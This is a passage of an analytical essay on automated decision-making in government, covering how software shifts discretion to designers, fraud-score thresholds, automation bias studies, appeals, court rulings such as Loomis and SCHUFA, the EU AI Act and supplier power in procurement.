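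Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, especially under laws with an "if this, then that" structure. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. A legal requirement such as "actively seeking work" doesn't have an "if this, then that" structure until someone rewrites it as specific conditions.

### What happens to the checks

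In principle, the legislature gains the most when legal rules are turned into software. It had spent a century trying to bind street-level officials with detailed statutes and general principles such as equality and proportionality. Software applies a detailed statute without regard to anything the statute leaves out, such as whether someone came by car. Bovens and Zouridis accept that this comes close to a perfect application of the law. But designers still have to define the vague terms and decide which systems to connect, which Bovens and Zouridis regard as a form of legislation. Dutch politicians approved the budgets and the legal amendments but never openly debated whether they wanted agencies of this kind.

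Internal checks also changed. A superior used to sign the official's decision, and in some welfare offices a lawyer read it before it went out. Once software decides the case, there is no official's decision to sign or read. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a later update, reports that managers in these agencies check how many cases the system processes, while technical staff control the system.

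Courts kept more of their power. Dutch claimants can appeal without a lawyer, and an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-grant software. One such ruling can correct a designer's choice for every student. However, a court can act only when someone appeals, and Zouridis and colleagues add that the detailed legislation needed for automation leaves judges less discretion too.

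Bovens and Zouridis also worry about rigidity, because a system that cannot take account of an unusual case is arbitrary, just as an official who ignores the rules is. To address this, they propose hardship clauses, panels of clients who review the system, and a guarantee that a staff member will assess a person's situation on request. To check the designers' power, they propose that parliament examine how software will carry out a new law before the law takes effect, that agencies report each year on their systems and the links between them, and that an audit office or a separate authority inspect those systems. They also want agencies to put their decision trees, forms and checklists online, where anyone can compare them with the law.

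### Did discretion move or disappear?

Eighteen years later, Zouridis and colleagues found that the designers had gained discretion. They drew on van Eck's studies of two Dutch systems. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of child benefit cases, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. Computers also decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The income figure from the tax assessment went into a national database, and other agencies used it to decide means-tested benefits. A designer's choice made for tax purposes could therefore change someone's benefits at an agency that had no part in that choice.

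Agencies had also changed how they built software. After several expensive failures with large systems, some let small teams of developers propose frequent minor changes. The agency that collects traffic fines housed its team in a separate building and let it develop ideas freely. Data analysts, a newer group, looked for patterns in the records and suggested which returns deserved a closer check. Zouridis and colleagues think both groups have considerable discretion. They also stress that formal authority has not moved, because a minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application or link.

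Whether ministers understand what they approve matters for the hypothesis about democratic decay. If they do, they have delegated a task and can take it back, but if they approve proposals they cannot assess, power has moved in practice while the law looks the same. Zouridis and colleagues cite a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that found political control of IT quite limited, but they say nobody has systematically studied whether democratic checks on developers have become stricter. Their evidence shows that developers make important choices, but it is much weaker on how often ministers or parliaments overrule them.

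Frontline officials have also kept some discretion. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which inspectors found strategic ways around their systems, and 2007 research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who concluded that automation had concealed frontline discretion instead of moving it. For *Automation and discretion*, De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Those who used a decision-support system reported slightly less discretion and a slightly more rule-bound style. Both effects were small, the first was statistically weak, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show that the software caused either. These inspectors also still visit businesses in person, so the survey tests the screen-level stage, not fully automated schemes, which would have no frontline officials to survey.

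### From statute to specification, code and data

Concerns about automation can shape policy before a statute exists. *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law review article by Citron, reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Denmark now drafts "digital-ready" legislation, written so that computers can apply it. Elected members vote on the resulting text, which is better than leaving the matter to programmers, but they may never hear about options dropped because they were hard to code.

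Next, an analyst writes a specification, which tells the programmers what the system must do. The legislature did not say whether a welding course counts as seeking work, whether a phone call to an employer counts as an application, or what happens to someone who was ill for half the month, so the analyst in the benefit office has to decide. Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory ways of reading the same legal text, and argues that anyone who codes it has to make interpretive choices.

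Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this stage in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool that would tell users how it applied to them. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. A user may have any combination of the three, so a correct tool has to deal with each separately. Only two did. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could get rid of a fraud debt by enrolling in school.

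Six of the teams included an advanced law student, and only one of those six built a correct tool. The law students generally understood the provision, but they gave their partners an outline or a flowchart that omitted some situations, and the partners guessed how to handle those. When one programmer was told of a mistake, he replied that the problem must be in the questions he had received, and the pair left the mistake in.

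The excerpt also contained a vague term, "undue hardship". Borrowers can escape a student loan if repaying it would cause such hardship, and courts have developed standards for deciding this. Six of the nine teams without a lawyer repeated the phrase and left users to interpret it. One omitted it and treated every student loan as inescapable. Five of the six teams with a law student turned strict readings of the courts' standards into firm tests. None of the participants noticed the errors in their tools.

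The teams were students working for a few hours, whereas an agency would have months and a testing department. The sample is also too small to measure how much a lawyer helps. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the usual advice to put a lawyer on the team. It also shows the difference between legal mistakes and policy choices, which people often confuse. Some teams mishandled the three debts, a mistake that anyone who knew the law could correct. But teams made policy when they defined "undue hardship" strictly, because a more generous definition might have been just as faithful to the law.

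Citron argues that programmers then routinely change the rules when they write the code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human languages, programmers rarely know the policy field, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than a weighing of several factors. Her example is the American food stamp rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of help. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to further exceptions, and a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Sometimes an office has already distorted a rule through its own informal habits and asks programmers to automate them.

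Her main case is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which began operating in September 2004. By April 2007, code writers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One imposed income limits on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, for patients with breast or cervical cancer, although neither federal nor state law allowed them. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law. Other errors wrongly gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Programmers took years to correct some of the rules, and in the meantime caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right result.

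American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. Citron's constitutional complaint is that the Colorado rules worked as new policy, although nobody had proposed them or given the public a chance to object. She is right that they affected claimants as new policy would. However, most of her examples plainly contradicted existing law, so careful testing would have caught them and consultation would have added little. Consultation is more useful for choices the law leaves open, such as how many job applications to require.

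Someone also has to decide what data the system will use. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form made applicants pick their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative applying on behalf of a child. State law entitled such relatives to apply, but the form was the only way to do it, so caseworkers could not help them. The person who wrote the menu had in effect repealed part of the statute. Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi make a broader claim in their research on Peru's system for targeting welfare, summarized in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*. To find poor households, the state has to turn poverty into data and categories, and they argue that this work influences who counts as deserving.

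Dutch agencies save effort by reusing each other's data, even when the laws involved define a term slightly differently. When an agency uses the tax definition of income for a benefit, it changes who qualifies, usually without anyone voting on it. Mistakes are also hard to undo. Zouridis and colleagues found that when an agency withdrew a decision, its staff sometimes could not delete the corresponding code from the system and could only attach a note that it was wrong.

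### Choosing a threshold

If the agency uses a risk score, it must also decide how high a score gets someone flagged, which is easy to mistake for a technical setting. Suppose 100,000 people receive the benefit and 2,000 of them commit fraud. The agency's analysts can set a fairly low threshold or a higher one.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent recipients flagged | 1,600 (80%) | 1,200 (60%) |
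| Fraudulent recipients missed | 400 | 800 |
| Honest recipients flagged | 4,900 (5%) | 980 (1%) |
| Share of flagged people who committed fraud | 25% | 55% |
| Share of all recipients classified correctly | 94.7% | 98.2% |

Both columns use the same model. Moving from the stricter threshold to the looser one catches another 400 fraudulent recipients and puts another 3,920 honest people under suspicion. Whoever picks the looser threshold has decided that catching one more fraudster justifies suspecting almost ten more honest people.

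Statistics cannot determine which threshold an agency should choose. The stricter threshold classifies more people correctly than the looser one, but so would flagging nobody. An agency that did that would be correct for 98% of recipients and catch no fraud. Overall accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false suspicion as equally bad, and there is no technical reason to think they are.

Comparing savings with costs does not settle the choice of threshold either. Suppose each fraud the agency catches saves €2,000 and each investigation costs €150. The looser threshold saves an extra €800,000 but requires 4,320 more investigations, which cost €648,000. The agency gains €152,000, or about €39 for each of the additional 3,920 honest people it investigates. The looser threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful investigation does less than €39 of harm. That might be true of a short telephone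 call, but it is clearly not true if the agency stops payments while it investigates, since the claimant could miss her rent. The right threshold depends on what the agency does to the people it flags, which the analyst who sets the threshold may not control or even know.

Averages can also hide how unevenly the errors fall. If a fifth of the honest recipients have irregular earnings and they receive half of the false flags, the looser threshold wrongly flags 12.5% of them and about 3% of everyone else. Some voters would accept that to protect public money, and others would consider it discrimination. Democracies normally leave such disagreements to people whom voters can remove from office.

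### Is code easier to oversee than caseworkers?

Defenders of automation can reply that legislators never saw these choices when caseworkers made them. Each caseworker has a private threshold for suspicion that no one else can inspect, while code applies the same threshold to everybody. Zouridis and colleagues agree that automation has made large agencies fairer and faster in many respects, since the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

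Even the Colorado case partly supports the defenders. Citron could count more than 900 wrong rules because the programmers recorded their corrections in release notes. Nobody could have listed the caseworkers' mistaken beliefs in the same way. But the caseworkers had been more accurate. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the system arrived to 7.4% the following year, when the national rate was 5.5%. The rules could be inspected, but many were still wrong, and thousands of people went without benefits while the state corrected them.

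The defence therefore holds only under certain conditions. First, somebody must be able to find the rules. In both of van Eck's cases, the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable". The agencies had extended old software for years, and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. Such a system may be uniform, but its rules are no easier to inspect than a caseworker's reasoning. An agency that wants the benefit of inspectable code has to keep the legal rules separate from the other software, record which provision each rule implements, and save every version so that a court can see the version that applied on the day of the decision.

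Someone outside the development team must also test the rules before they affect anyone, since Escher's participants did not notice their own errors. Testers could invent claimants, including some with several problems at once, and compare the software's results with answers lawyers have worked out in advance. Open questions, such as the welding course or the fraud threshold, have no correct result to test against, so the team has to pass them to a minister, a legislature or a public consultation. The agency must also be able to change a bad rule quickly, because it affects every claimant at once, as happened nationally under Australia's Robodebt scheme.

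An agency could meet all these conditions, and if it were well run, its legislature might then have more control over policy than it had when a thousand caseworkers made the decisions. But meeting the conditions costs money, and agencies often automate to save money. Buying the system from a company can make access even harder.

### Registers and impact assessments

Some governments have adopted a version of what Bovens and Zouridis proposed and now publish information about their systems. The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. The United Kingdom has a standard form for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools, and in February 2024 it made the form compulsory for central government departments. Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places a planned system in one of four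 levels according to its likely effect on people. Systems at higher levels need stricter safeguards. Departments must publish the results of the assessment.

Compliance was poor when outsiders checked it. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found that only about 5% were in the register, though registration was not yet a legal duty. In the UK, where registration was required, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 records by that January. Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 automated tools in the Canadian government in 2024, when departments had published about 20 impact assessments. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of those tools do not help make decisions about individuals and need no assessment. The Dutch comparison has a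 similar problem, because the count includes experiments.

A complete register would not necessarily reveal the choices either. A department can truthfully write that a system "helps staff to prioritise cases for review", name the data it uses and confirm that an official makes the final decision, without mentioning the threshold for flagging a case or how many honest people are flagged. Canada's questionnaire comes closer to revealing these choices, because a department has to consider a system's effects on people before using it. But the department answers the questions about its own project, and legislatures don't have to read the answers.

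To put the threshold back in public view, the benefit agency would have to publish the results for both the threshold it chose and the one it rejected. This would not help anyone cheat, because knowing how many people a score flags doesn't show anyone how to avoid a high score. A member of parliament could then ask the minister why the agency chose to investigate 4,900 honest people when it could have investigated 980.

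## Can officials, tribunals and courts still correct an automated decision?

A minister's answer about the threshold might change how the agency treats future claimants, but a claimant who has already received a wrong decision needs her own case corrected. She may get that correction from the official who reviews the software's result, an internal review at the agency, a tribunal or a court. Each needs different information to find the mistake.

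### Following one mistake

Suppose the claimant on the welding course receives a €400 training grant, and the tax authority's database records it as wages. The benefit agency's software compares that figure with her claim form, which lists no wages, and recommends stopping her payments for undeclared earnings. The recommendation is wrong because benefits law doesn't count a training grant as earnings.

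The reviewing official can stop the mistake before it harms the claimant, but only if the official can see that the recommendation depends on one €400 entry from the tax authority and has enough time to ask what the money was. If the screen shows only a risk score and the words "undeclared earnings", the official has nothing to check. Danaher described this position in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), using an invented story in which a bank refuses him a loan. He can talk to the bank's staff, but they don't know why a credit-scoring company rated him a high risk, because the company keeps its formula secret.

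If the official approves the recommendation, the claimant can ask the agency to review the decision. She knows about the grant, but this helps only if the refusal letter mentions the €400. Otherwise she might send in old payslips to prove she lost her job and never think of the grant. A second official who checks the same database will find the same entry and confirm the refusal.

A tribunal is independent of the agency and can hear her in person. To see what went wrong, it needs the entry, the legal definition of earnings, and a record of how the software applied that definition on the day of the decision. It might then notice that the agency had used the tax authority's definition, in which case it would restore her payments. But a tribunal normally decides only the case in front of it, so the agency could pay her without changing the software.

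A higher court can rule that the agency may not use the tax definition at all, which would help everyone with a training grant. The court would need evidence about the system, such as who chose to import the tax figures and how often those figures are wrong. The supplier may hold this evidence, or nobody may have written it down. Few claimants can afford to take a case to a higher court, and the agency can end the case by paying the claimant before the court rules.

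### Do reviewing officials catch mistakes?

The common fear is that the reviewing official will accept the computer's recommendation too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms: people may fail to act because the system gave no alert, or they may follow its advice despite evidence against it. For example, an official might stop the claimant's payments on the system's advice even though the college's grant letter, already in the file, is evidence against doing so.

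Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for this bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants in the first experiment (605 people) and the second (904) were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

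The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the earlier participants in training and experience, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered. The design also measures only whether people trust a machine more than they trust an expert, so it would not detect officials who defer too readily to both.

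In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested more directly whether human reviewers remove discrimination from an AI's advice. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. Some participants received no advice, some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others received advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI was advising them and warned that the second might lead them to discriminate.

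Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. With only two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would have matched the advice about half the time. These professionals therefore hardly deferred to the AI, but they did not filter out its discrimination either. The fair AI reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place, partly because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. In interviews, they said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. These findings are not direct evidence of how benefit officials behave, but officials also have managers and targets and may face similar pressures.

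Judges seem fairly willing to disagree with software. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or reoffend. In the first randomised field trial, the judge saw a score in some of the 1,891 cases. Decisions made with a score matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but the rates of wrongly predicted reoffending were not significantly different from those without one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign of over-reliance so far. In Virginia, the influence of such scores even fell over time, whereas one would expect it to rise if judges were gradually giving up their own judgment.

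This evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Grimon and Mills, whose own trial comes next, point out that an earlier report on the judicial experiment evaluated only one judge. Judges are also more independent than a caseworker whose manager counts closed files. Overruling the software does not always improve the decision, either. In Virginia, judges departed from its advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used helpful facts it lacked, such as violent charges against an adult. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted very little.

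The best evidence that reviewers can improve outcomes comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose scores the teams could see, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

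The workers' notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through old records, so they spent more of the discussion on the current allegation and on what had changed in the family. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Nobody could test this directly because the law did not allow the algorithm to decide by itself. The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, so the result should ideally be replicated elsewhere. However, Grimon and Mills registered their design in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the agency didn't control.

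Unlike the official in the training-grant case, these workers knew which records the score used, had information it did not use, and could discuss the family with colleagues. These advantages probably matter more than whether an official is generally trusting or sceptical. Training might help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias in a sample from the United States Military Academy than among the general public, although the academy also selects its students, which could explain some of the difference. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce the opposite problem, rejecting good advice because it came from a machine.

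### When human review protects the system

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict only decisions that software makes without human involvement, and an agency can avoid these restrictions by having an official approve every result. Others rely on officials' freedom to overrule the software. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it. Green found that most research gave little reason to expect these policies to work. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a recommendation sometimes made oversight worse, because people trusted it more even when it was wrong.

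His larger objection is that human-oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. A legislature that would not let an unreliable fraud score stop payments on its own may accept it if an official has to confirm it. If the official can't tell good scores from bad ones, the rule reassures legislators without protecting claimants. When a mistake comes to light, the agency can also blame the official who approved it, even though that official didn't choose the system and may have had four minutes to review the case.

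The official also has no say in designers' earlier choices, as Santoro (2026) points out in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*. She might notice that the €400 was a grant, but she could not change the decision to import tax data and might not know about it.

Green would require agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it, with evidence that the proposed human review works, and to obtain democratic approval of that justification. This requirement is sensible, and agencies can meet it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test the review. The agency randomly chooses which cases come with the software's recommendation and compares officials' errors with and without it. This works even where the law requires a human to decide, and it also gives a range for how well the software could have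 done alone.

Such a test is better than counting how often officials disagree with the software. European and British guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that a decision is automated in practice, but occasional disagreement doesn't show that officials are catching errors. If a system is right in 97% of cases, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97% of the time, and so would an official who rejected 3% of its decisions at random. An agency has to know which decisions the official changed and whether the software had got them wrong.

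The newer evidence weakens Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Even in 2021 he acknowledged an exception, a study of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their tool's errors. But he still seems right that governments write human review into law without checking whether it works. Most of the research concerns predictions, where an official has to guess better than the software. Spotting a factual error, such as a grant recorded as a wage, should be easier if somebody shows the official where the figure came from.

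### Why appeals leave most errors in place

When officials miss a mistake, correcting it depends on an appeal by the person affected. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions and gets 3% of them, or 30,000, wrong. If 5% of the people affected by these errors appeal, the tribunal hears 1,500 of their cases. If 60% of those appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects 900 errors and the other 29,100, or 97%, remain.

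The table shows that improving the tribunal hardly changes this. The last row assumes that 20,000 of the errors come from one fault, such as treating grants as wages, and that appeals are spread evenly across kinds of error.

| What changes | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 29,100 (97%) |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 1,500 | 28,500 (95%) |
| Three times as many people appeal | 2,700 | 27,300 (91%) |
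| The agency finds the shared fault and reopens every case it affected | 20,300 | 9,700 (32%) |

If a thousand caseworkers had made these errors, appeals would leave just as many uncorrected, but the correction in the last row would rarely be possible because the mistakes would have many causes. Software repeats its mistakes, so a few successful appeals can lead the agency to everyone affected, if someone there reads tribunal decisions to look for repeated errors. Australia's government failed to do this when tribunal members repeatedly ruled against debts raised under Robodebt.

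The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of those affected. Green notes that a right to human review puts the burden on individuals after the harm has happened, and that many of them lack the means or the knowledge to use it. A claimant whose payments have stopped may have to look for a lawyer while struggling to pay the rent. Opacity makes this worse because people are least likely to appeal against mistakes they cannot see. For example, a claimant whose letter cites only "undeclared earnings" may conclude that she filled in the form incorrectly.

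A low success rate on appeal is weak evidence that an agency's decisions are good, although agencies sometimes cite it. Suppose that 200,000 of the million decisions were correct refusals, and that 5% of those people also appeal and lose. The tribunal then hears 11,500 appeals and allows 900, so fewer than 8% succeed, even though the agency made 30,000 mistakes. A high success rate is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean only that people with hopeless cases do not appeal. To learn how often it is wrong, the agency has to draw a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody challenged, and have qualified people decide them again.

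### Secret scores in American courts

A court can require an agency to fix a fault for everyone, but the claimant must first prove that the fault exists. American and European judges have taken different approaches when a company's secrecy hinders that proof.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the six-year prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whom the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had rated a high risk in a report seen by the sentencing judge. The company that sold COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge could find out how the tool had weighed his answers. Loomis argued that this denied him due process. The court disagreed, because he could check the answers and public records behind the score and argue that the score was wrong. It required future reports to carry written warnings about the tool's limits and told judges not to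 treat a score as the determining factor in a sentence.

Checking the inputs would have helped the claimant with the training grant, because her problem was a wrong fact. It doesn't help someone whose score gives accurate facts unreasonable weight. Green sees a deeper contradiction in the ruling, which upheld the sentence because the judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score. Scores can improve sentencing only by influencing it, so there is no reason to use them if they may only support sentences that judges would have chosen anyway.

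Houston's school district bought software that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software company kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the information available. Correcting one teacher's score could also change her colleagues' scores, and the district did not want to recalculate them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

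The Houston judge did not order the company to reveal its code. He reasoned that the company could keep it secret, but that a public body might then have to stop using it for decisions of this kind. This shifts the burden of secrecy from the person affected to the agency, which was free to buy something else. The ruling has limited authority as a precedent, though, because it only allowed the case to go to trial, and the trial never took place.

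Katyal's *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar result in West Virginia. A 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding fall from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor began using a secret algorithm, and she could no longer afford to stay in her family home. A federal court found that the contractor had not disclosed the factors in the algorithm or any reasons specific to her, and that this created an unacceptable risk of error. Disabled people in Arkansas also went to court after an algorithm cut their hours of home care.

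One difference from *Loomis* is that the software seemed to decide more in these cases. In West Virginia it set the budget, whereas in Wisconsin a judge could say that the score had made no difference. An agency might conclude that it can keep its system secret as long as an official signs each decision and claims to have reached it independently. That would give a court's approval to the loophole Green describes.

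### SCHUFA and Dun and Bradstreet Austria

The EU Court of Justice partly closed that loophole in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the company told her only the score and the general method. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and gives people a right to information about the logic involved. SCHUFA argued that the bank, rather than SCHUFA, had made the decision.

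The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have owed the woman an explanation, since the bank lacked the information to give one and SCHUFA would not have made the decision. Danaher's invented loan refusal has the same gap. After the judgment, a score may still be open to challenge when a human makes the final decision. The court did not settle how much influence counts as "strongly". An official who follows a score in 99% of cases probably draws strongly on it, but a judge who follows it in 70% might not.

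In February 2025 the same court decided what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after Dun and Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her creditworthiness. The court held that she had a right to know the procedure and principles Dun and Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

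The court also handled trade secrets differently from Wisconsin's. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exempt from disclosure everything that a company calls a trade secret. A claimant still depends on the regulator having enough expertise to understand what it receives, and the right to an explanation does not entitle her to a better decision. But with an explanation, the woman on the welding course could have learned about the €400 and then dealt with the problem herself.

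### The law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse their output. Authorities that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and power.

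Proving that an authority has broken these rules could be difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a court can't easily establish that automation bias distorted a review unless it knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. For questions such as fairness, there may be no agreed answer. Expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which reports a hiring and lending experiment by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, recommends giving reviewers clear guidance on overriding AI advice and regular data on the outcomes of their own decisions. An authority could document both, which would give a court something firmer to examine than the official's state of mind.

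The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority relies on the output of a high-risk system for a decision that seriously harms them. The authority must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the older restriction on solely automated decisions, this right also applies when an official made the final choice, so it would cover most benefit cases. The right would not guarantee that an explanation matches what the model did.

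Claimants will have to wait for most of this. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August of that year to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably be of little use before those duties apply. In the meantime, people in the EU have to rely mainly on data protection law, the court's two credit-scoring judgments and their own country's rules on administrative decisions.

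The United Kingdom has instead loosened its restrictions. It used to prohibit significant decisions made solely by automated means, unless the person had consented, a contract required the decision or another law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally allows them, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person about it, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which at least makes it harder to avoid the rules with a token signature.

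A British agency can therefore automate a decision first and offer human review afterwards. This could work well for someone who knows the decision was wrong and has time to challenge it. In the invented example, 95% of the people who received a wrong decision never asked for a review.

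## How much public power passes to the companies that supply the systems?

A successful review helps other claimants only if the agency can change its software afterwards. Managers can tell the benefit agency's own developers to fix a program that treats training grants as wages, but if a company supplies the program, the contract determines whether the company must fix it, how long it can take and what it can charge. The company may also have decided to treat the grants as wages before any official knew there was a decision to make.

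### Buying a policy along with a product

US federal law exempts contracts from the public consultation that agencies normally hold before they adopt a rule. Procurement law deals mainly with price, competition and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase. This approach works well enough for office furniture, but Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that it fails for machine learning, because whoever designs such a system has to make policy choices.

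They find these choices in what a system optimises, which outcome it predicts, what kind of model it uses, which past cases it is trained on and what it shows the official. For example, a company could train the benefit agency's fraud score on past overpayments because those are in the agency's records. But the agency's own mistakes cause many overpayments, so the score would direct investigators to people whose cases the agency tends to get wrong. Nobody would have voted for this policy, and the agency might not know it was following it.

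Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the *Loomis* case. Wisconsin does not allow judges to use gender as a sentencing factor. The state said that it gave men and women the same assessment but compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. When the case reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such scores was "a serious constitutional question". He then advised the court not to hear the case, because it was unclear how COMPAS took gender into account. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about using gender in the score, and concluded that the state had left the decision to the company. A legislature could have debated the question, which has reasonable arguments on both sides. For example, women reoffend less often than men, so a score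 that ignores gender may exaggerate the danger women pose.

Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County could supply the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how they would measure success. Officials may have discussed these questions without recording the answers, but an agency that didn't write down its aim will struggle to show later that the product achieves it.

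Procurement law leaves the benefit agency free to specify in its tender what the score must predict, and to keep the choice of threshold for the minister. Mulligan and Bamberger would require an agency to obtain expert advice, justify its choice and make it visible to the public whenever a design choice limits officials' later discretion or favors one value over another. For the expertise, they looked to federal teams of engineers such as 18F, which helped other agencies with their technology. The Trump administration closed 18F in 2025.

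Some systems don't go through even ordinary procurement. Research described by Tech Policy Press found that AI proposals can bypass local governments' normal bidding process, so it is unclear who should examine them. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* reports that representatives of Britain's technology department call its partnerships with AI companies "collaborations" rather than procurement, on the grounds that the department intends to develop the tools further instead of using them off the shelf.

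### Why agencies find it hard to leave

An agency that regrets its purchase can in principle switch to another supplier. Trade secrecy makes this harder, because the agency can't tell a rival exactly what the old system did. The old supplier may also have stored years of records in a format that only its own software reads well. Once the agency's own developers and experienced caseworkers have left, it may have no one who can judge whether a rival's system is better.

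Updates give the supplier another kind of control. A company that hosts a model can change it for every customer on the same day. The agency's tests of the old version then provide little evidence about the new one, and a tribunal can't rerun a decision on a version that the company has retired. Agencies still want updates, since companies also use them to fix mistakes. But agencies need advance notice, time to test the new version, and continued access to the old one until the period for appeals has passed.

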